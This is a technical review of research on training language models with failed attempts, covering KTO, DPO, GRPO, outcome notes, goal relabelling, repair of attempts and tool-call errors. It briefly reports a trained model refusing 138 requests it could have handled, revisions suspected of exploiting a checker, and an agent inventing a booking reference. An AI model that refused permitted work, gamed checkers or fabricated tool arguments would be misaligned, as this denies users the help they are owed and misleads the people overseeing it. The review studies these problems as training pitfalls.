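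When Zhu and colleagues trained on failures alone, they kept the problems on which every attempt had failed. This did no obvious harm, perhaps because Qwen2.5-Math already solved most of MATH, which would leave few such problems. Llama succeeded 13% of the time on the benchmarks before training, and a model with that success rate would fail all four attempts on 57% of problems if they were equally hard. A developer using KTO should therefore check whether it helps to include problems that the model always fails.

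### What the bad example is compared with

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate of how much training on successes and on failures helps. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on new problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to their fitted curves, doubling the number of problems reduced the error rate by only about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on the harder MATH.

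Setlur and colleagues then sampled solutions to the same problems from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model and trained the original model on up to four correct ones per problem. This worked about as well as doubling the number of problems. The model's own solutions were more probable under the original model than the teachers' solutions, which made them easier to learn without memorising. Adding many more solutions per problem eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. The checker tested only the final answer, so some "correct" solutions contained wrong or irrelevant steps. When they inserted more bad steps into correct solutions, training on them produced a model worse than the one that had written the solutions.

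Failures could correct this, but only if the training identified the bad step. DPO on pairs of a whole correct solution and a whole incorrect one did no better than SFT, because it penalised the sound steps in a failed solution along with the mistake. Setlur and colleagues therefore restarted the model from different points in each failed solution to see how often it could still reach the right answer. A step's advantage is

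chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

In one experiment, researchers cut each failed solution just after the step that left the lowest chance of success and used the shortened version as the bad example. A model trained on pairs of good examples and these bad ones did as well as a model trained with SFT on eight times as many problems.

The eightfold figure refers to the amount of data. On the fitted curves, eight times as much data reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to restart the model so many times.

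Comparing two outputs can also improve a model when neither is good enough to imitate. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a public collection of preference pairs and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the better response in each pair lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the score slightly, to 64.5.

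They tested the idea under controlled conditions by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on replies with different numbers of bold headings:

| Training | Headings per reply |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both replies | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards its targets, which had fewer headings than it normally wrote. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the replies and far past either one. The last two rows show that the difference caused the change, since reversing it had the opposite effect and removing it had almost none. The model also made nearly every word a heading, because a pair of replies determines which way the model moves but not how far.

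In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average to 63.4. Training it on the original Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o judged answers from much stronger models, gave 63.0.

Geng and colleagues' theoretical explanation, worked out for a simple classifier, is that moving a student towards a weak teacher and away from a weaker one can improve it even if imitating either would do harm. However, the student got worse when the preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model with 32 or 14 billion, and both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely during training. They suspect that the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so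 training discouraged good behaviour.

These experiments are strong evidence in favor of comparing outputs, but they do not measure failures in the same sense as the mathematics experiments, because the worse response in a pair was often weaker but not necessarily wrong. DPO also trains on both a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, whereas KTO may have only one of them.

### Fresh and stale attempts

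Whether failures help also depends on which model made them and when. Fresh attempts by the model being trained contain each mistake about as often as the model makes it. A fixed collection can contain errors that the model no longer makes or never made, and penalising these errors causes the squeezing effect described in the previous section.

The average effects of successes and failures are also equal only for fresh attempts. Once the model has changed, old attempts no longer represent what it would write, and how a loss handles this starts to matter. Chen and colleagues' loss and GRPO give the same first update. On old attempts, GRPO cuts off the update when a token's probability has moved too far, while Chen and colleagues' loss reduces it more gradually.

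Xiong and colleagues found that correcting for stale data improved RAFT, which trains only on successes, more than adding failures did. Adding GRPO's probability ratio and limits to RAFT raised its average on Qwen from 52.3 to 56.1, and GRPO scored 0.2 points higher than that. Adding the ratio without the limits gave a lower score than using no correction. A study that compares ordinary SFT on successes with GRPO therefore changes both the use of failures and the handling of stale data, and could attribute to failures an improvement that came from the correction.

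Sampling new attempts did not make DPO clearly better than success-only training either. When Xiong and colleagues repeatedly collected new pairs from the model and trained on them with DPO, the model averaged 48.8, compared with 52.3 for RAFT. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test and got 48.9 with DPO and 48.3 with SFT on successes. Both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but on different sets of benchmarks. In these mathematics experiments, failures helped most clearly in GRPO-like methods or in pairs that isolate a bad step. None of these comparisons tests KTO.

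### Replications and unreliable checkers

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that training on failures alone is less dependable than Zhu and colleagues' results suggest. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on failures alone only matched DAPO at pass@32. On a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, training on only successes or only failures damaged the model's reasoning, and only training on both improved it steadily.

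Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out when it was trained on successes alone. Training on failures alone led to no steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. Zhu and colleagues had also seen accuracy decline when they continued failure-only training for hundreds of steps.

Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 parts for successive updates, while Zhu and colleagues used four, so Tang and colleagues' model trained on staler attempts. This may explain some of the disagreement, but they did not test it. Their results did support giving successes less weight than failures. Zhu and colleagues' version, which gives successes a tenth of the weight of failures, scored about one point higher than DAPO on each of the three models, averaged over five benchmarks. In separate tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving successes half the weight of failures worked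 best.

Failures are especially useful when a checker's failing verdicts are more reliable than its passing ones. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this case with programming problems in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. On three programming benchmarks, 21% to 65% of the Qwen3-4B solutions that passed the public tests were incorrect.

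Xu and colleagues therefore trained only on failures and multiplied each update by the share of attempts in the group that passed. Groups in which everything failed had no effect, which fits Xiong and colleagues' finding. Versions without this weighting did worse. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
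| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Both, with successes at reduced weight | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| Failures only, weighted by group | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With 512 attempts, the failure-only model solved far more problems than the original model or the GRPO-trained model. On a single attempt, the GRPO model scored ten points higher than the failure-only model, even though its training had rewarded many incorrect programs. A developer who can run many attempts and pick out a correct one would prefer the failure-only model. An airline's agent can't book a flight many times and choose among the results, so GRPO's higher pass@1 matters more for that job. Variety in the model's attempts could still help such an agent during training, because if it sometimes solves a hard task, later rounds can learn from that success.

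Xu and colleagues' method also requires reliable failure labels, and both BFCL and the old τ-bench airline tasks marked some acceptable behaviour as failure. Training only on failures would then penalise that behaviour, with no successes to offset the penalty. Tang and colleagues did not test search or coding agents, so their results don't show how the balance between successes and failures changes when an attempt includes tool calls.

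## Turning failures into text the model can imitate

Training a model to imitate a failed attempt unchanged teaches it to repeat the mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by changing the prompt, the text the model learns to write, or both. Training can then use the failed attempt without a step that lowers its probability, whereas KTO would include such a step.

In the flight example, the model in attempt B booked 21 May instead of 22 May. In attempt C it looked up an invented booking reference and told the customer that no such booking existed. Here are four ways to turn these attempts into training examples:

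| Method | What the model reads | Target from attempt B | Target from attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the outcome | The request, with a note that the attempt fails | B unchanged | C unchanged |
| Replace the goal | A request that the attempt did satisfy | B unchanged, for a customer who wants 21 May | C unchanged, for a customer who gave that reference |
| Repair the attempt | The original request | B with the date corrected | A new attempt that asks for the reference |
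| Show the failure | The request and the failed attempt | A new attempt that books 22 May | A new attempt that asks for the reference |

### Marking the outcome in the prompt

The simplest method is to label each prompt according to whether the attempt that follows succeeded. The developer trains on all the attempts with the ordinary SFT loss, then always uses the success label at test time. If the model learns to distinguish the two cases, it will write the wrong date only when the prompt has the failure label.

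In theory, this gives the same result as discarding the failures. For a request x and an attempt y, Bayes' rule gives the distribution that the model should learn for the success note:

p(y | x, success) = p(y | x) · P(success | x, y) / P(success | x)

This is the distribution of successful attempts, the same target as in SFT on successes. In the lever game from earlier, a model asked for success would still pull the right lever only two thirds of the time. Failures can help only because the model uses the same weights for both notes. Training on attempt B under the failure note gives the model practice at looking up reservations and searching for flights. Some of that practice carries over to the success note, but the wrong date can carry over too.

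Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, tested this method, which they call negative-aware training, on Llama-2 chat models. GPT-3.5 first tried about 7,000 school maths problems three times each, using a calculator as its tool. This produced about 9,000 successful attempts and 12,000 failed ones. They then trained the Llama models on 2,000 or 5,000 of the successes, either alone or with 10,000 failures. As a control for simply having more data, they also trained on the same mixture without any notes. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems:

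| Model and number of successes | Successes only | Failures added, no notes | Failures added, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

The largest gain was 8.7 points, for the smaller model with few successes, but 7.5 of those points came from adding the failures without notes. The notes added between 1.2 and 2.5 points in every row. As the model and the number of successes grew, adding failures without notes helped less and eventually hurt performance, but the notes slightly more than offset that loss.

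Successes also helped much more per example. Adding 3,000 successes raised the 7B model's score from 55.9 to 64.2, about as much as adding 10,000 failures with notes.

The top row probably overstates what failures contribute. Every model made two passes over its data in batches of 64, so the model trained on 2,000 successes had about 60 updates, while the one also trained on 10,000 failures had 375. Some of the benefit may come from the additional updates, which more passes over the successes could also have provided.

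A revised version of the study, *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), used different training settings and added other baselines. The 7B model averaged 51.0% when trained on successes only, 54.9% with unmarked failures added and 55.9% with marked failures added. With DPO, it averaged 49.6%. The study did not include KTO.

The wording of the notes hardly mattered. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" during both training and testing lowered average accuracy from 63.6% to 63.3%, and using a pair of random strings gave 64.0%. The notes therefore work by distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, regardless of what the words mean.

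On the maths problems, adding failures improved accuracy up to about 11,000 failures, after which it levelled off. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the model answers with a search engine, adding 500 failures to 500 successes helped, but accuracy declined when Wang and colleagues added 1,000. The model did benefit from all 1,000 when they divided the failures into two groups, according to how much the answers overlapped with the right one, and gave each group its own note. With two notes, the 7B model gave an exactly correct answer 29.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% with one note for all failures and 27.4% with successes only.

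The source of the failures mattered far more than the notes. Adding 10,000 failed attempts written by a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B instead of GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy even with the notes, by 3.2 points when the training data included 2,000 successes and by 6.2 points when it included 5,000. Much of the benefit in the table therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model, even though its answers were wrong. A developer who trains a model on its own failures probably won't get the same gain.

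### A failed attempt with robots

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. Their simulated tasks contain hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. They fine-tuned two policies on a mixture of successful and failed runs, adding "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction, and asked for success at test time.

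On 31 unseen versions of the tasks, with three attempts allowed, the policy π0.5 solved seven after training on successes alone and two after training on the mixture. DM0.5-MEM, a policy with a memory of earlier camera frames, solved six with successes alone and one with the mixture. These numbers are small, but an earlier checkpoint of π0.5 also did worse with the mixture (three solved instead of five), and both policies did worse with it on the versions used in training.

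A difference in design could explain much of the disagreement with negative-aware training. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data, so failures were added to the successes. Xie and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, so each step spent on a failure replaced one spent on a success. They acknowledge this and do not claim to know why performance fell. The two studies are compatible if a failure helps the model more than no example but less than a success. The robots' failures may also have contained less worth copying, because many are repeated attempts at an approach that the trap makes impossible.

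### Replacing the goal

A trajectory that fails one task can be a correct solution to another. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier whose price is below a certain limit, compares seven suppliers, and picks one just above the limit. It has failed, but the same work would satisfy a request to compare the seven suppliers' prices.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) automates this idea, which comes from a reinforcement learning method called hindsight experience replay. A language model first classifies the failure and discards attempts with serious flaws, such as invented results. It then lists what the attempt achieved and writes a new request to match, leaving the attempt itself unchanged. A different language model checks that the attempt satisfies the new request.

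GPT-3.5 supplied 500 successful and 3,000 failed attempts at tasks from WebArena, in which an agent operates websites, and 2,144 of the failures received a new goal that passed the checks. Ding ran the same procedure on ToolBench, whose tasks require calls to web services. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent of test tasks solved, were:

| Training | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 44.6 |
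| Failures with their original goals | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| The same, marked as failures | 14.5 | 55.6 |
| Successes only | 17.8 | 61.2 |
| Successes and failures with new goals | 26.5 | 72.6 |

Marking the failures helped by less than a point here, and the model still scored lower than with successes alone. Giving the failures new goals helped much more. The last row also includes a DPO stage, which trains the model to associate each attempt with its new goal rather than its original one. Without that stage the model solved 24.0% of the WebArena tasks, so imitation accounts for 6.2 of the 8.7 points gained over training on successes alone.

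Part of this gain came from accurate goals, and another part probably came from having more data. When Ding gave the failed attempts random goals, the model still solved 20.4% of the tasks, more than with the 500 successes alone. When the pipeline accepted new goals without a confidence threshold, human annotators judged 15.0% of the goals invalid, and the model solved 22.3% of the tasks. With all the checks, 2.9% of the goals were invalid.

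Replacing the goal works well for attempts that did sound work but stopped early or broke one condition of the request. In a version with a single checking model, the gain on WebArena was 11.0 points from attempts that stopped early and 9.6 points from those that broke a condition. The gain from failures caused by a tool error was only 2.0 points, because an attempt that crashes has achieved little.

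A careful checker should reject attempt B with its new goal. If the customer had wanted 21 May, the model's booking for that date would be right, but its earlier search for flights on 22 May would be wrong. Attempt C fits its new goal better. If the customer had supplied the reference that the model invented, the lookup would be the right call and the answer would be true. But this example teaches the model to look up a reference it has been given, and the original problem was that it didn't ask for a missing one.

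### Repairing the attempt

A developer can also keep the original goal and have a model correct the attempt. Usually, the developer tells the model what the checker found wrong, lets it revise the attempt, and runs the checker again. The revised attempt becomes an ordinary SFT example, without the feedback that led to it.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed to reuse failed attempts in *TRIP-Bench* because its tasks are so hard. An agent uses 18 tools to plan a trip of several days while a simulated customer keeps adding and changing requirements. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced about 120,000 attempts, and only about 500 were fully correct. In many of the others, the model had still used the tools sensibly and reasoned coherently. Shen and colleagues kept the tool calls and their results, told the model about its errors, and let it revise the rest in up to three rounds. About 9,000 attempts then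 passed the evaluation.

They then discarded two thirds of these, keeping only those with full marks for reasoning and planning, because they were concerned that some revisions had exploited the checker. That left about 3,000, still six times as many as the attempts that were correct from the start. Shen and colleagues combined them with data from another collection to prepare Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for reinforcement learning. After both stages, the model scored over 20 points higher than the original under the more lenient of two scoring rules, and more than 10 of those points came from reinforcement learning. These scores don't isolate the effect of the repaired attempts, so the main evidence for repair is that it produces usable data where successes are extremely rare.

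This kind of repair works only if the failed attempt gathered the right information. Attempt B already contains the flight list for 22 May, so the model only has to correct the date in the last call. The developer must then rerun that call to get a matching confirmation. Attempt C contains nothing usable except an error message. Correcting it means asking the customer for the reference at the start and continuing from the reply, which amounts to a new attempt.

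Feedback can also add information to the target that the model will not have later. If the checker's feedback includes the right flight, a revised attempt may book it without searching. Imitating that attempt would teach the model to guess, as it did in attempt C. A developer should therefore check that each value in a repaired call comes from the customer or from an earlier tool result.

Another way to repair a failed attempt is to keep its correct steps and mask the wrong ones, but the developer first has to find the error, which a later section covers.

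### Showing the failed attempt to the model

If a failed attempt appears in the prompt, the loss does not cover it, so the model can read the mistake without learning to write it. In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompt the model being trained with a maths problem and a stronger model's incorrect solution, and ask it to find the errors and solve the problem correctly.

The method adds this to GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Early in training, some attempts in each group start from the failed solution, which makes a success more likely. The share of these attempts then falls to zero, so by the end the model works on every problem without help. The method still has a negative gradient, because GRPO makes the model's own wrong answers less likely, but it never trains the model to produce the stronger model's mistakes.

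For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 37.0% to 42.4%. With DAPO, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 43.5%.

Bi and colleagues also tested a version closer to imitation. A teacher model sees the failed solution, the student does not, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Average maths accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter student rose from 26.7% to 29.0%. The average on three benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 21.6% to 39.1%, but almost entirely because of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy rose from 22.5% to 77.6%. Most of these questions have four options, so the student had been scoring at about chance. Much of the increase may come from the student learning to give its answers in the expected form.

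As with negative-aware training, the benefit depended on which model had produced the failed solution. Seeing a stronger model's failed solution helped the model most, and seeing one of its own helped little. Failures from a weaker model, or from a different problem, made it less accurate than no help did. The stronger model's failed solutions usually contained a longer stretch of correct reasoning before the first error. Removing either the correct part or the part with the error reduced the benefit, so the model seems to use both.

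The same approach should work for attempts B and C, since the prompt would show the model a wrong date or a failed lookup and the target would be a fresh attempt. But Bi and colleagues tested it only on reasoning problems, and a booking agent might also need the checker's verdict in the prompt to spot the mistake.

### Imitating wrong reasoning unchanged

One set of experiments seems to suggest that none of these changes is necessary. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B solve maths problems and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned other models on about 3,600 right solutions, on the same number of wrong ones, or on a mixture, with no marks in the prompt. On maths, neither kind was consistently better. The table shows the average on three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning:

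| Model | Before training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

Models trained on wrong solutions scored 10 to 15 points higher than models trained on right ones. The advantage averaged only two points when the training problems came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the test was mathematics. Two of the five models showed no advantage in that case.

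Tian and colleagues attribute the effect to the variety of the mistakes. They argue that right solutions resemble one another, so the model overfits to a few patterns, while wrong ones expose it to many kinds of reasoning and keep it exploring. They found that models trained on wrong solutions did spread their probability over more options.

The paper's own data give reasons to doubt this account. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 3,660 wrong maths solutions into nine kinds of error and put 2,599 (71%) in a single category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests a problem with how the answer was checked rather than with the reasoning. If so, the errors are less varied than the explanation requires, and many of the "wrong" solutions may have been sound.

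Longer training also did not make right solutions more harmful, whereas overfitting should get worse with more training. The 7B model trained on right solutions scored 30.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after five passes through the data and 32.7% after twenty. The 32B model's score rose from 46.8% to 54.3%. Training on right solutions gave worse results from early on.

The difficulty of the problems is a simpler explanation. A model mostly fails on hard problems, so the wrong solutions probably cover harder material than the right ones. This would also explain why the model learned the wrong solutions more slowly and why the mixture, half of which was right, did about as well as wrong solutions alone. The result of Tian and colleagues' training method also supports this explanation. The method gives more weight to examples on which the loss is falling slowly, without using the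 right and wrong labels, and it raised the 7B model's general average from 65.6% with the unweighted mixture to 67.3%. Training on right and wrong solutions to the same problems would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of correctness.

For Llama-3.1-8B, part of the advantage of training on wrong solutions was that it did less damage than training on right ones. The model scored 66.5% on MMLU before training, 62.1% after training on wrong solutions and 42.0% after training on right ones.

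### Which mistakes the model copies

These experiments all indicate that failed attempts contain much worth imitating. Wang and colleagues measured this more directly by testing how well a model predicted 100 successful attempts it had not trained on. Adding failures to its training data improved the predictions, but the gains levelled off well below those from adding more successes.

The model also copied mistakes, and these showed up in its tool calls. In the successful attempts that Wang and colleagues used for training, 4.0% of actions called the calculator incorrectly. In the mixture of successes and failures, 15.3% did. On new problems, the trained 7B models reproduced the difference:

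| Training | Problems solved | Incorrect tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.6% | 3.6% |
| Failures added, no notes | 44.4% | 10.5% |
| Failures added, with notes | 46.9% | 7.9% |

The notes reduced incorrect calls by about a quarter, but the model still made more than twice as many as the one trained on successes alone. It nevertheless solved more problems, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the failures had improved its reasoning and planning. With a calculator, solving more problems is worth the extra bad calls, because each one uses one extra turn and the model can try again. An agent that changes bookings or issues refunds may not be able to undo a bad call, so a higher score on maths problems is weak evidence for training such an agent on unedited failures.

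The risk also depends on where the mistake is. Attempt B is mostly correct but has an error in one argument, so repairing it removes the error from the target and keeps nearly everything useful. Attempt C goes wrong at the first step, so it contains little to imitate. The model can learn to ask for the missing reference only from a target that includes the question, and producing that target requires a new attempt or a thorough repair.

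## Wrong arguments, needless calls and missing questions

The effect of labelling examples as bad is easiest to test on single decisions, because each label covers only one call or one reply. In the flight example, attempt B fails because one call has the wrong date, and attempt C fails because the model invents a reference instead of asking for it. Several groups have trained models against mistakes like these, and some also trained a model on good examples alone.

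### Types of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, made an early attempt to classify bad tool calls, which they call tool hallucinations. They distinguish four types. The model may choose a function that is irrelevant or does not exist, repeat a call and get the same result, format a call incorrectly, or make up an argument's value. The invented reference in attempt C is an example of the last type.

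A model can also err by not making a call. It may answer from memory when only a tool can supply the answer, or say that it cannot help when a suitable function is available. Training against bad calls can make these errors more common.

### Planting errors in correct calls

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, applied KTO to function calls. Their method, HiTEC-KTO, starts from a checklist of eight common errors:

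- a wrong function name
- the wrong number of calls
- a missing required argument
- an argument of the wrong type
- an empty argument
- an argument that the request does not call for
- a format that a program cannot parse
- extra text around the call

None of the eight items on the list covers a well-formed argument with the wrong value, such as the wrong date in attempt B or the invented reference in attempt C.

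A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first adapts the checklist to each function. For each error, it writes an example request, a call containing the error, an error message and a note on how to correct it. The template for these checklists leaves out the first two errors above. The large model then receives a real request with its correct call and changes the call to include one of the errors. In one example, a user wants the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list, which takes two calls. The changed version also passes n = 4 to the area function, although that argument belongs only in the other call.

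Cui and colleagues took their requests and correct calls from a public function-calling dataset. They labelled the original calls good and the damaged ones bad, and trained on 12,000 labelled examples with KTO. The method takes little compute because no tool has to run. But the bad examples contain mistakes that a different model was told to make, and the model in training may rarely make them. As the softmax arithmetic showed, penalising a rare mistake can do more harm than good.

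### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Every request comes with a correct call and a damaged one, which gives DPO the pairs it needs. When Cui and colleagues tried DPO, the damaged calls became less likely, as intended, but so did the correct ones. Pal and colleagues had predicted this effect, called likelihood displacement, for answers that differ in one token.

Cui and colleagues also found that the gradient almost vanished during training. They argue that DPO can learn very little from two nearly identical calls. This argument is less convincing, because DPO gives a pair half the maximum weight when the two calls have similar log-ratios. Where the calls differ, the update still raises the right token's score and lowers the wrong one's. The gradient also shrinks once DPO has learned to tell the two calls apart, which may happen quickly when the errors follow a short checklist.

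They argue that KTO avoids both problems because it weights the two calls separately. Let a_w be the weight on the correct call and a_l the weight on the damaged one. Take a token that appears in both calls, with probability s_w in the correct call and s_l in the damaged one. Training changes its score in proportion to

a_w · (1 − s_w) − a_l · (1 − s_l)

Cui and colleagues conclude that the score rises if a_w is greater than a_l. This is true before the error, where the two calls are identical and s_w equals s_l, but not always after it. In the earlier booking example, the model gave a token of the flight number a probability of 0.9 after the right date and 0.7 after the wrong one, so that token's score would rise only if a_w were more than three times a_l.

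The condition also fails at the start of training. If good and bad examples count equally, KTO begins with a_w equal to a_l, and its first update on a pair points in the same direction as DPO's. After that, the call whose log-ratio is closer to KTO's reference point gets more weight. In the earlier example, with the good answer's log-ratio at −5 and the bad one's at −25, a_w is 3.4 times a_l, which is just enough to raise the flight number's score again. If the correct call has risen to +20 and the damaged one has fallen to −5, a_l is more than twice a_w, and training pushes down the tokens before the error.

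KTO therefore does not prevent the correct call from losing probability at first, but it resists larger losses.

Cui and colleagues' experiments do not show whether KTO avoided the problem in practice, because the researchers tracked the probabilities of correct and damaged calls under DPO but not under KTO, and they report no accuracy figures for DPO. They compared KTO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a second model scores the outputs. On the Seal-Tools benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.3 with KTO and 8.2 with PPO. The comparison mostly shows that the scoring model was unreliable, since it had given a high score to a response full of stray code.

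### What HiTEC-KTO improved

Cui and colleagues tested the trained models on five public datasets, one of which includes requests that need several functions. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's output that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model produced. The table gives the average F1 for function names and arguments together. It compares the Llama models with their own versions before training, and the Qwen models with Hammer, a family that other researchers built by running SFT on Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes.

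| Model trained with KTO | Comparison | Comparison score | HiTEC-KTO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Same model, before training | 48.29 | 69.62 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Same model, before training | 64.67 | 73.38 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Hammer2-0.5B | 53.53 | 64.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hammer2-1.5B | 68.98 | 69.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hammer2-3B | 68.44 | 68.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hammer2-7B | 73.10 | 73.65 |

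The Llama models improved a lot, but training on correct calls alone might also have helped them. Compared with the Hammer models, which had been through SFT, the smallest KTO model led by 11 points and the other three by less than one. Hammer was also trained on different data, so even the 11-point lead may not come from the bad examples.

Cui and colleagues did not run SFT on the same correct calls alone, so their results don't show how much the damaged calls added. Much of the improvement may be in format, which SFT teaches quickly. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 1.9 on Seal-Tools, which suggests that it could hardly write a usable call. For Llama3-8B, putting the checklists in the prompt and letting the model revise its first call raised the average to 65.5 without any training, which is most of what KTO achieved. On Llama3.1-8B, the same prompting gave only 66.4.

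One experiment shows that the choice of bad examples matters. After KTO, the four Qwen models averaged 79.0 on Seal-Tools when the large model had planted errors using only the general checklist, and 89.2 when it had used the function-specific checklists. This result does not show how either set compares with using no bad examples.

Evidence from code completion suggests that the missing control could have done well. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in programs, using pairs of a correct completion and a plausible wrong one. SFT on the correct completions alone came within one point of ORPO, a method that also trains against the wrong ones. DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper's explanation for the small gap between SFT and ORPO is that a carefully chosen set of correct completions already contains most of the information in the pairs.

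HiTEC-KTO helped less with arguments when a task took several steps. Cui and colleagues gave the models the results of earlier calls and had them write the next one. Llama3.1-8B's score for function names rose from 47.51 to 67.15, but its score for names and arguments together rose only from 10.77 to 14.09. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Hammer2-7B on names (58.15 against 43.03) but lower on names and arguments together (14.65 against 17.24). These tasks often require the model to copy a value from an earlier result. The checklist covers missing arguments, empty arguments and arguments of the wrong type, so training on it gives the model little practice at choosing between two well-formed values.

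Cui and colleagues also counted Llama3-8B's errors by type on Tool-Alpaca, one of the five datasets. Before training, format errors were common, and empty arguments were the most frequent argument error. After training, format errors made up a much smaller share of all errors, and no single type of argument error dominated.

### Calling, asking and declining

A model also has to decide whether to call a function at all. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is a benchmark for this decision. Each request comes with four possible responses: answer directly, call a function, ask for missing information, or say that the available functions cannot help. Every request needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. The model's choice is the response to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length in the main results.

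A language model created the harder cases by rewriting ordinary requests. It removed a required value from some, so that the right response is to ask for it. It replaced others with requests on the same topic that the function cannot handle. For example, a model with access to student records might get a request for grades.

Ross and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in three ways. The first was SFT on ordinary tool-use data, and the second was SFT on the same data plus correct When2Call responses. The third was the ordinary SFT followed by reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a relative of DPO, on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. The 8B model chose as follows:

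| Right response | Model's choice | Ordinary SFT | SFT with When2Call | RPO on When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call (1,295 requests) | Call | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| | Decline | 7 | 9 | 138 |
| Ask (1,062 requests) | Ask | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| | Call | 738 | 284 | 259 |
| Decline (1,295 requests) | Decline | 218 | 520 | 850 |
| | Call | 537 | 282 | 106 |

SFT on good responses corrected most of the errors it was meant to fix, reducing calls with a missing value from 738 to 284. RPO lowered that number only a little further. RPO helped most on requests that no function could handle, where it reduced unsuitable calls to 106, compared with 282 after SFT. But the RPO model also refused 138 requests it could have handled, and it asked for missing information slightly less often than the SFT model.

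RPO looks better on BFCL. The 8B model's accuracy on real users' calls was 62.2% after ordinary SFT, 57.5% after SFT with When2Call and 62.5% after RPO. On BFCL's irrelevant requests, the three versions correctly made no call 36.3%, 61.0% and 78.1% of the time, respectively. Ross and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice scores can understate how well models trained on When2Call perform, because these models overfit to the exact wording of the answers they saw. RPO's lead over SFT was larger when the models wrote their own responses and GPT-4 Turbo classified them.

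The two When2Call models differ in more than their use of bad examples. The preference dataset was larger and had a higher proportion of requests for which a call was right. To protect the model's ability to make calls, Ross and colleagues also added an equal number of pairs, each containing a correct call and a damaged one. Some of the damaged calls had wrong values, which the HiTEC checklist does not cover. These pairs are very similar to those on which Cui and colleagues' DPO run failed, yet BFCL accuracy held up at 8B. On the 4B model, it fell from 57.9% to 54.0%, compared with 51.7% after SFT. Near-identical pairs therefore do not always make this kind of training fail, at least when the data also include pairs that differ more.

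### The same good examples with and without bad ones

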